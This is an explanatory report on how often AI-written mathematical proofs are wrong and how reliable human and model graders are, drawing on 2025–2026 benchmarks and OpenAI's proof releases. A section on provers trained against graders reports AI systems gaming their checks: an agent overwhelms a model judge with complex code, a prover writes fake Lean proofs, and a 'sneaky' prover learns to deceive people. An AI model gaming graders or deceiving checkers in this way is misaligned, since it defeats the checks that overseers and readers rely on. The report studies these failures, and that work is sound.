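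The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Xena, the definitions a reader would need to check take up about 5,600 lines, spread among more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, called the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a wrong definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that let in extra groups would leave the theorem true but weaker, and the proof could still go through, so somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines.

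## How often are informal proofs written by AI wrong, and where do the errors hide?

When an AI system writes a proof in prose, a mathematician in the field can usually understand the theorem easily but may doubt whether the argument is correct. The most direct way to measure how often such arguments fail is to have experts grade many of them. Researchers first did this with olympiad problems, and in 2026 they moved on to unpublished research questions.

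### Olympiad problems and known theorems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 an unreleased OpenAI model solved five of them, scoring 35 points. According to Greenbot's *AI reaches human-level math reasoning at IMO 2025* (2025), former medallists graded the proofs independently and had to agree on the marks.

A year later, the strongest models were failing only on the hardest problems, if at all. A system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models officially entered the 2026 olympiad and scored 30 points, one more than gold required. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that four of the system's six proofs got full marks. The official graders gave the other two, for Problems 3 and 6, one point each, although AI graders had given them credit.

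*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the same problems with stricter scoring, giving seven points for a complete proof and none if an essential step was missing. A different AI model audited each proof, and three past medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 completed the contest. Weaker models attempted Problem 3 eighteen times without solving it.

Errors also seem to be uncommon when the theorem already has a published proof. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI proofs with human proofs of the same statements. An AI judge looked for mistakes, and two experts reviewed everything it reported and confirmed 26 errors over three runs. The study counted 371 AI proofs that took a different route from the human one, so the confirmed errors affect at most about 7 per cent of the proofs. The true rate could be higher, because the experts looked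 at only 18 of those 371 and would not have seen most errors that the AI judge missed.

### Research questions

First Proof is a series of tests that use research questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not yet published, so a model can't have seen the answers. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, released the first ten questions in February 2026 for anyone to try, and didn't grade the results. When they tested GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think themselves, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI thought at least six of its own attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed out possible holes in at least one of them. For some questions, OpenAI had also picked the best of several attempts by hand.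 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the models had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" and that all of them together had solved perhaps eight questions.

The second round was much better controlled. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new questions, with no human help. They got 39 proofs instead of 40 because a technical fault left one system without an answer to one question. Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written which. Two or three of them read each proof and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. If a proof contained a gap, referees classed the revisions as minor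 if they judged that a specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair.

The editors judged five proofs essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to twelve. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected nineteen, so 22 of the 39 failed. That failure rate makes AI proofs look worse than they are, for three reasons. First, software faults corrupted the run of one system, Princeton's Momus, and only one of its ten proofs passed, compared with 16 of 29 from the other three systems. Second, at least five of the failed proofs were presented as partial, and such a proof is much less likely to mislead a reader than one wrongly presented as complete. Third, the organisers had already tried the questions on several leading models, which solved none of the ten. Failures would probably be rarer on questions that had not been screened this way.

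For the third round, in October 2026, the organisers introduced negative marks to discourage systems from submitting wrong proofs. Two or three referees scored each proof between −1 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this threshold allows minor errors that are easy to correct. The table combines the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) with the list of systems in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

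| System | Underlying models | Correct, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 (it left five unanswered) |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, whose weights are public | 0 |

A good model evidently does not guarantee a good proof. ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra, but one did better than Astra alone and the other did worse. Siege left some questions unanswered, yet two of the five proofs it submitted still fell short. All of Humanize's proofs contained major errors, according to the First Proof (2026) press release.

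These samples are small, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third rounds because both the questions and the marking changed. But the best system still got one in ten research questions wrong under marking rules that allowed small errors. A reader who has one such proof and no expert opinion on it has reason to consider that it may be wrong.

### Where the errors hide

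In the second round, the referees often found that AI systems explained the routine parts of a proof in great detail but rushed the hardest step. In one proof, which did pass, the system explained that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. Readers need roughly the opposite, and this uneven detail can make a proof look more careful than it is.

The question about matroids, structures that generalise the idea of independence, produced a good example of an unjustified step. The mathematicians who set it, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, expected a good system to guess the right answer and construct the right map, but thought it might struggle to verify that the map always lands where it should. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro explained the easy material clearly, but for this crucial verification it wrote a vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments" and cited important works unrelated to the claim. None of the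 four systems passed on this question.

Errors also hide in citations. The referees counted at least a dozen proofs, out of 39, with a citation that was wrong, irrelevant or invented. In the most extreme case, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was answering a question about maps between four-dimensional boxes. It attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the question, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the "quoted" result was essentially the statement that the system had been asked to prove.

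That invention was easy for Guth's colleagues to spot, but a slightly misquoted theorem can be much harder to catch. Another question was whether a certain random process has at most one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro relied on a real theorem that holds "almost everywhere", meaning that there may be exceptions with total probability zero, but cited it as though it held everywhere. Dealing with those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem, and the proof skipped it. The editors noted that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

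Momus divided a question about lattices into cases, solved an easy one, and made no real progress on the rest. The referees found no mistake until the end, where Momus relied on an unjustified claim to declare success. Referees can't reliably find missing cases just by comparing a proof with another one, though. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, the AI judge marked three proofs as incomplete because they omitted a case about cubes that a longer human proof had covered. The experts overruled it because the theorem did not require that case.

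A mistake can occur anywhere in a calculation without making any single line look suspicious. Momus's answer to Guth's question began with two false inequalities, and one referee showed they were false by rescaling the boxes. If both boxes become *c* times larger, the left side of each inequality grows by a factor of *c*⁴ and the right side by *c*⁵, so the inequalities can't hold for boxes of all sizes. This check is like comparing units in physics and takes much less time than going through the derivation, but most sign errors have no comparable shortcut.

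Lastly, a proof can be valid but prove something easier than what was asked. The UCLA system answered Guth's question with a long proof of a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. This is the only one of the five kinds of error that Lean's kernel would accept.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, which it grouped into 372 families of results. They are by far the largest collection of AI-written research proofs, and they come from a newer model than any in First Proof. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code, so readers can judge the other 400 or so only as prose. The three papers with the sign error had no Lean code, and OpenAI withdrew them within a day.

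Three out of 400 is 0.75 per cent, which would be an excellent record for any group of authors. But it isn't an error rate, because it counts only the errors that somebody has found. Suppose that a share *e* of the 400 papers contains a fatal error, and that readers have found a share *d* of those. The expected number of withdrawals is then 400 × *e* × *d*. The same three withdrawals are consistent with very different error rates:

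| Share of fatal errors found so far (*d*) | Error rate that would give three withdrawals (*e*) |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.75% |
| One in ten | 7.5% |
| One in fifty | 37.5% |

Nobody knows *d*, but it was probably not close to 1 after a day. The three withdrawals are also a poor guide because they were not independent. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others borrowed from it, so OpenAI had found only one mistake. A mistake would have led to one withdrawal if no other paper relied on the flawed one, and might have led to eleven if ten did.

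OpenAI also revised fourteen other papers. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an out-of-date citation among the changes. Presumably only some of these changes were trivial. Anyone who believed a broken proof was misled, even if the author later repaired it and avoided a withdrawal.

The published proofs are a selection, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about the model itself. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, published the results that the company judged significant enough. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many failed proofs the model wrote for the other problems, or how many of those looked convincing. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked the company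 to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Not all of the published papers claim complete solutions. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

Review since then has been patchy. Soon after the release, Kevin Buzzard looked through thirty papers connected with number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of them had a Lean proof. By 29 November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) mentioned only three withdrawals, but added that some of the corrected papers had contained errors that invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland expected most of the proofs to be right or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious. He worried mainly about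 the papers without Lean code.

Accounts also differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae says that outside experts detected it. This affects how reassuring the small number of withdrawals is. If the company systematically checked all 722 papers, few fatal errors may be left, but there could be many more if a specialist found this one by chance.

Poor writing makes it harder for outsiders to help find errors. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When an expert gives up on a paper, any errors in it remain and are not added to the count of known errors.

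Checking a random sample would be far more informative than waiting for complaints. If specialists carefully read 40 randomly chosen papers from those without Lean code and found no fatal errors, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 7 per cent of those papers have one, assuming they would have noticed every such error. Nobody appears to have done this yet. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that any one of these papers may well be right, and to treat its publication as weak evidence that it is.

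### The Yang–Mills claim

For about two weeks, readers had even less information for judging OpenAI's most ambitious claim in physics. On 26 October 2026, the company announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which means giving a rigorous mathematical foundation to equations that physicists already use. This is one part of a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's proof doesn't address the other part, about the "mass gap", which asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles.

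OpenAI released neither the 1,147-page prose proof nor any Lean code, though both existed. In its announcement, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the company dated the prose to 9 September and the completed formalization to 16 October. It gave the material to the committee of five physicists led by David Gross. Outsiders could not check any of the steps or see exactly what "existence" meant in the theorem. They could rely only on the company's word and the reputations of five people who had not yet given a verdict. A group of mathematicians that advises AI companies on releasing results called on OpenAI to publish the details immediately.

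The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean, but withheld the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked that the formal statement matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. They relied on Lean to check the argument, so their approval was not a review of the written proof.

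By late November the committee had released the prose as well, according to a later post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. The members defended the delay by saying that OpenAI had approached them with an unsolicited claim, and that they felt responsible for checking it before distributing it. The blogger, a fierce critic of the project, replied that OpenAI had already publicised the claim, so keeping the proof secret only protected it from challenge for a month. His argument is stronger, because the need for careful checking justifies delaying an announcement but not withholding the evidence after making one.

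Besides the theorem that the committee approved, the released manuscript covers a theory of quarks and a proposed unified theory of particles. The blogger describes the committee's assessments of both theories as highly incomplete. OpenAI's announcement, as he quotes it, mentions a finished formalization only for Yang–Mills existence. The other two theories apparently have neither an expert's endorsement nor a completed Lean proof.

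## How reliable are the people and models that grade informal proofs?

Every error rate for informal proofs depends on graders, who can reject a correct proof or accept a wrong one. Accepting a wrong proof usually does more harm, because other people start building on it, whereas an author can defend a correct proof that was rejected.

### How often do experts agree?

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with olympiad experience marked about 5,000 AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect. Most of the problems came from high-school competitions. About a tenth of the proofs each went to two judges, and the two marks matched for 90.4 per cent of these. If each judge is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the other, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. Then (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, so *p* is about 5 per cent.

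The true figure is probably higher, because two judges who overlook the same error also agree. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one judge missed an error that the other caught, so in some proofs both judges presumably missed the same error. Judges could also decline to mark a proof they found too convoluted.

Experts agree less about whether the reasoning in research-level proofs is sound. In *IMProofBench* (2025), pairs of graders agreed 93.7 per cent of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7 per cent of the time on whether the argument contained incorrect logic, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. Finer marking scales also reduce agreement. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two expert markers gave the same mark to only 32.3 per cent of 65 student answers.

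High agreement can mean little if almost everything gets the same verdict. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged comments from reviews of natural-science papers. Two scientists agreed 85.8 per cent of the time on whether a comment was correct, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the Open Proof Corpus, about 43 per cent of the proofs are correct, so chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, and the 90.4 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.8.

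### What do journal referees check?

An editor typically sends a mathematics paper to one or two specialists, who work unpaid and anonymously. They judge whether the result is new and interesting and whether the proof is correct. Few journals require them to verify every line, and many referees concentrate on the main ideas and the steps where they expect trouble. Publication therefore means that a specialist found the argument convincing, but it does not guarantee that every step is valid.

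Even exceptional effort by referees may not be enough to certify a proof. *Annals of Mathematics* had twelve referees for Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which he announced in 1998. They gave up trying to certify all of it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. The journal published the paper anyway, in 2005. Hales and a large team completed a formal proof in 2014, which showed that the referees were right about the theorem. While working on it, the team also published a list of errors in the original proof that needed correcting.

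Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, found an error that is more worrying because nobody had been looking for it. Around 2000, while lecturing on a paper he wrote in 1993, he discovered that one of its key lemmas was false. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing. He replaced the lemma with a weaker one that was enough for the main results.

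In another paper, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov claimed to prove a theorem to be true, but Carlos Simpson published a counterexample in 1998. Simpson had not identified the faulty step in their proof, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. He later wrote that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments known to be correct. These experiences led him to proof assistants. AI models don't have the reputation that kept people from checking Voevodsky's papers closely, but their proofs often resemble correct ones.

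### How good are model graders?

A model grader receives a problem, a proof and instructions, and returns a verdict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) prints several examples of these instructions. One is to read from the beginning and stop at the first bad step. Another is to act as an olympiad official and fail any proof with a missing case or an unjustified key claim. Some graders also receive a reference solution and a marking scheme.

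*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 expert-marked solutions to olympiad-level problems. Models had to sort the solutions into four categories, from correct to incorrect, without seeing a reference solution. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the right category 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing.

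An automatic grader can rank AI models well and still be unreliable on an individual proof. Luong and colleagues gave their grader reference solutions and marking guidelines, and its scores for 14 AI models had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with the experts' scores on two sets of problems. The correlations were this high partly because each score was an average over thirty problems, so mistakes on individual proofs largely cancelled out. The team found that the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions.

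Models do better when they only have to decide whether a proof is right or wrong. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3 per cent of the time, almost as often as two human judges agreed with each other. But 64 per cent of these proofs were wrong, so a grader that rejected every proof would have scored 64 per cent, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4 per cent. Dekoninck and colleagues also had four models judge their own and one another's proofs. Three of the four judged their own proofs least accurately, which is a reason not to rely on a model's assurance that it has checked its work.

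An accuracy score doesn't show how many of a grader's mistakes are false acceptances. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the figures needed to work this out. Mathematicians marked every step of 200 AI-written solutions to recent competition problems, and their marking went through three rounds of review. A solution counted as correct only if every step was correct. GPT-5 accepted 6.3 per cent of the wrong solutions and rejected 14.3 per cent of the correct ones, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 80 per cent of the wrong ones.

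Weak graders mostly fail by approving nearly everything. In one solution, the proof of a general equation covered only one input. The human markers objected, but the model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

Recognising that a proof is wrong is also easier than finding the mistake. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the first incorrect step in each flawed solution, it succeeded only 62.7 per cent of the time. An author who relies on a model grader's explanation may therefore repair the wrong part of a proof.

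All these models date from 2025, and current ones are probably better graders. But the models that write proofs have improved too, and mistakes by stronger models can be harder to catch. In the same study, every grader spotted errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote them.

### What is an acceptance worth?

The probability that an accepted proof is correct depends on both the grader's error rates and the share of submitted proofs that are correct. Suppose a grader accepts 95 per cent of correct proofs and 10 per cent of incorrect ones, and half of 1,000 submitted proofs are correct. The grader accepts 475 of the 500 correct proofs and 50 of the 500 incorrect ones, so an accepted proof is correct with probability 475/525, or about 0.90.

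Now suppose only one proof in ten is correct. The same grader accepts 95 of the 100 correct proofs and 90 of the 900 incorrect ones, so the probability falls to 95/185, or about 0.51. The grader is as good as before, but there are many more wrong proofs for it to let through. In general, if a share *p* of the submitted proofs is correct, Bayes' theorem gives

P(correct, given acceptance) = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)).

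The table replaces the assumed rates with measured ones. The model rates come from Pandit and colleagues. The human row uses the 5 per cent estimate from Dekoninck and colleagues, on the assumption that judges are as likely to accept a wrong proof as to reject a correct one.

| Grader | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong proofs accepted | Probability that an accepted proof is correct, if half are | The same, if one in ten is |
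|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed grader | 5% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Human judge (estimate) | 5% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 6.3% | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| o3 | 9.5% | 24.1% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 41.1% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The human and model figures come from different problems, so the table doesn't show whether people grade better than GPT-5. The models' false-rejection rates are also imprecise because they rest on only 42 correct solutions. But when correct proofs are rare, a low false-acceptance rate matters much more than a low false-rejection rate. Approval by Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore much weaker evidence that a proof is correct than approval by GPT-5, even though Claude Sonnet 4 rejected fewer correct proofs.

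Readers seldom know what share of the proofs being graded are correct. In First Proof's second round it was 17 out of 39, counting proofs that needed minor revisions as correct. The share is probably far lower among purported proofs of famous conjectures. A single passing grade from a model should therefore persuade a reader much less for a proof of a famous conjecture than for a solution to a routine exercise.

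### Why do more graders add so little?

A second grader would help greatly if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, as would a second proof checker. Two graders with the assumed rates would then both accept only 1 per cent of wrong proofs and about 90 per cent of correct ones. If one submitted proof in ten is correct, approval by both graders rather than one would raise the probability that a proof is correct from 0.51 to 0.91.

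But suppose 8 per cent of wrong proofs contain an error that neither grader can recognise, and the graders' other mistakes are unrelated. Each grader still accepts 10 per cent of wrong proofs, but both accept just over 8 per cent, so approval by both raises the probability that a proof is correct to only 0.55. Requiring ten such graders to approve would lower it to about 0.45, because the unrecognisable errors would still get through and a correct proof would have ten chances to be wrongly rejected.

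Model graders seem to share blind spots. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model checked each proof for errors eight times. Experts then reviewed 150 of the proofs that passed all eight checks and estimated that 7.5 per cent of such proofs had a substantive error. If the checks had been independent and each had missed one error in ten, only one wrong proof in 100 million would have passed all eight. Unanimity was still informative, because the experts found substantive errors in 30.2 per cent of the proofs that passed seven of the eight checks.

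Other studies have found that repeating the grading helps only a little. In the Open Proof Corpus tests, taking the majority verdict of five attempts raised GPT-5's accuracy from 89.3 to 90.8 per cent. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over as many as 16 quick attempts by a smaller model and found almost no improvement. Letting the model reason for longer on a single attempt helped much more.

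Combining different models can work better. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared automatic marks with human marks on 90 proofs. Single marks from a Nemotron model had a correlation of 0.563 with the human marks, and averaging five raised it to 0.726. Adding Gemini as a second judge raised it above 0.8. Averaging reduces a model's random mistakes, but only a different model can correct the mistakes it makes every time.

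Different models can still miss the same errors. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave each of three inexpensive models a correct proof and a marking scheme for comparison. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three models accepted.

Model judges tend to assume that the problem they are grading is stated correctly. *QEDBENCH* (2026) included an algebra problem that asked for a proof of a false statement. Human graders noticed the error and gave the submitted "proofs" zero, but the model judges rewarded them. Another problem asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that was true in only one direction. When AI solvers gave a counterexample to the false direction, model judges marked them down for not following instructions. Adding more judges that make the same assumption would not correct these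 errors, and would make the wrong grades look better supported.

### What happens when a prover trains against its grader?

The calculations so far treat a grader's error rates as fixed, but those rates can rise when a prover adapts to the grader. Even a prover that doesn't adapt can get a wrong proof accepted by trying repeatedly. If a grader accepts one wrong proof in ten, and a prover submits ten unrelated wrong proofs, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 65 per cent.

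Choosing among several attempts can also help if some of them are correct. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem and pick the best by comparing them in pairs, which raised the share of correct proofs from 26 to 47 per cent. When a problem is too hard for the model, however, the same procedure selects its most convincing incorrect proof.

Reinforcement learning adds another danger because it trains the prover to produce more of whatever the grader rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a toy task in which a model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table, but the grader checks only the last pair. An answer with only the last pair correct gets the same reward as a fully correct answer, so the reward doesn't train the model to get the first five right. Similarly, a proof grader that checks the algebra but accepts "by standard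 arguments" in place of a justification wouldn't train the prover to justify those steps.

In *Gaia2* (2026), which concerns AI agents carrying out everyday tasks, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its answers, which overwhelmed the model judge and led it to pass answers it should have failed. The developers fixed this by adding a check on style. Formal provers can exploit incomplete checks too. The model in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) began producing fake Lean proofs, but its developers could write a program to detect the forbidden constructions. No comparable program exists for a vague paragraph of prose.

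The best-known attempt to train a prover to be checkable is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024). They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prover earned a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so that it learned to recognize the latest misleading ones.

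Kirchner and colleagues compared this game with rewarding a prover only for correct answers. That produced the most accurate prover, but its solutions were hard for people to check in a limited time. According to OpenAI's announcement, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimised ones. The game kept solutions easier to check but gave up some accuracy, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". Over successive rounds of training against a small model, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately, so the training had also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people.

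The experiment's results don't carry over directly to research mathematics. The researchers could tell whether a solution was right by comparing its final answer with a known one, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that the verifiers in such games learn from ground-truth labels. An unsolved problem has no known answer, and a proof can reach a true conclusion by a faulty argument. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a modified game to reduce the loss of accuracy.

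In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a prover and a grader on full proofs. Experts first scored a sample of AI-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the grader was rewarded for predicting those scores. But the grader could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting a flaw that wasn't there, so they trained a meta-verifier to check whether the problems the grader reported were real. Most of the prover's reward came from the grader's score, and the rest came from assessing its own proof accurately, so it gained some reward by admitting a mistake.

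In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human help. It ran the grader several times on each proof and had the meta-verifier check any reported problems. If no run found a genuine problem, the proof counted as correct. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if the grader cannot recognise some kind of error, proofs with that error enter the training data as correct, and the next grader learns to approve them.

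Experts who marked the final proofs found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had also passed all 64 of its own checks. Despite prolonged training against a grader, the prover had evidently learned to write correct proofs and not just persuasive ones, at least on competition problems.

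Later systems also keep grading separate from proof writing. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* describes Google DeepMind's Aletheia as having one component that writes a proof, one that checks it and one that revises it. AI graders can still fail on the hardest problems, as when they overrated two of the Nemotron system's proofs at the 2026 olympiad.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) suggests treating a gap between an automatic grader's scores and human experts' scores as a possible sign that a system has learned to game its grader. In the paper's own check, experts marked one full run from each of two models without knowing the automatic scores, and their marks were consistent with those scores. Readers should look for such a comparison before giving much weight to a model grader's approval, especially if the prover trained against that grader or a closely related one.

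## Does a formal proof vouch for the paper published beside it?

Graders of prose proofs make many mistakes, so a reader given a long AI-written paper with a Lean proof may hope that nobody needs to grade the paper. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is a good test of this, because the company published both versions and outsiders have compared them.

### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had found a flow that does blow up. Around 10,000 copies of the model worked together and had a proof about 88 hours after the search began.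 GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, spent another 17 hours producing and verifying a Lean version. OpenAI released the Lean code with a 166-page paper and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

The Clay Institute's official description of the problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them is enough. In statements A and B, flows always stay smooth. In C and D, a smooth external force may act on the fluid, and some flow breaks down, either in unlimited space (C) or in space that repeats periodically (D). OpenAI's theorem settles C and D. Its fluid starts at rest, and the force drives a vortex that becomes narrower, longer and faster. The terms in the equations grow enormous as the flow nears breakdown, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

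The experts who have commented don't doubt that a flow with an external force qualifies for the prize, although The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took OpenAI's decision not to claim it as a sign that the company did. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" (*AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago also considers the Clay problem settled but thinks the more important problem is still open. Most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up with no external force. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) analyses flows that behave like OpenAI's near the blow-up, and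 Howlett reports that its results rule out extending OpenAI's method to the unforced problem.

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the page that introduces the Lean code, describes the two main theorems as statements C and D for every positive viscosity. Hindustan Times reports that even Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who has criticised the release, thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. This is weaker evidence than the documented comparison that volunteers made for the Riemann proof, but the dispute is about the 166-page paper, and nobody seems to seriously dispute the formal statement.

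### Four extra derivatives or five?

On 6 October, Hansen and two colleagues published their comparison of the paper with the code. Bastounis and colleagues describe two places where the paper and the code differ. The easier one to follow is Lemma 8.6, which concerns undoing a derivative.

The lemma starts with a smooth function *F* on a plane that repeats in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and has an average of zero. The aim is to find another such function, *φ*, whose rate of change in one fixed direction is *F*, and to bound the first *m* derivatives of *φ* using derivatives of *F*. The paper's argument is a count of how many derivatives of *F* this bound needs.

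1. Write *F* as a sum of waves. Each wave has a label *k*, which is a pair of whole numbers, and larger numbers mean finer ripples. Write |*k*| for the size of the label.
2. Taking the derivative of a wave in the fixed direction multiplies it by a number proportional to (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂, so undoing the derivative means dividing by that number. It is never zero, except for the label (0, 0), which *F* doesn't contain. But it can be small: about 0.07 for (5, −2) and −0.03 for (12, −5). At worst, the division enlarges a wave by a factor proportional to |*k*|.
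3. Taking *m* derivatives of *φ* enlarges the wave by a further factor of about |*k*|ᵐ.
4. A bound on the derivatives of *F* limits how large its fine waves can be. If the bound covers *m* + 4 derivatives, the wave in *F* has size at most about 1/|*k*|ᵐ⁺⁴. Multiplying by the factors from steps 2 and 3 leaves 1/|*k*|³.
5. Add up all the waves. The number of labels of size about *r* is proportional to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which is finite.

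Four extra derivatives are therefore enough. With only three, step 5 would give the sum of 1/*r*, which grows without limit.

The closest theorem in the Lean code uses five. Its proof relies on a general-purpose lemma that sums terms of size 1/|*k*|⁴ instead of 1/|*k*|³, and getting the smaller terms takes one more derivative of *F*. Bastounis and colleagues found the same *m* + 5 in related theorems elsewhere in the code.

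Both bounds are true, although the headline of Reed (2026), *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, calls the difference an error. The paper's bound follows from the five steps above, a standard calculation. Lean has checked the other bound, which is weaker because it requires one more derivative of *F*. Since *F* has derivatives of every order, m+5 will often do as well as m+4. The later steps of the Lean proof evidently work with m+5, but that doesn't guarantee that the paper's later steps would.

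The second discrepancy is in inequality (10.19), where the argument differs as well as the result. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates the paper's main theorem, which constructs one flow that starts from rest and blows up. Statement C makes the stronger claim that no smooth flow with bounded energy can continue forever under the same conditions. The proof must therefore rule out a second flow that starts the same way but does not blow up. It considers two flows with the same start and shows that the difference between their velocities, *w*, is zero.

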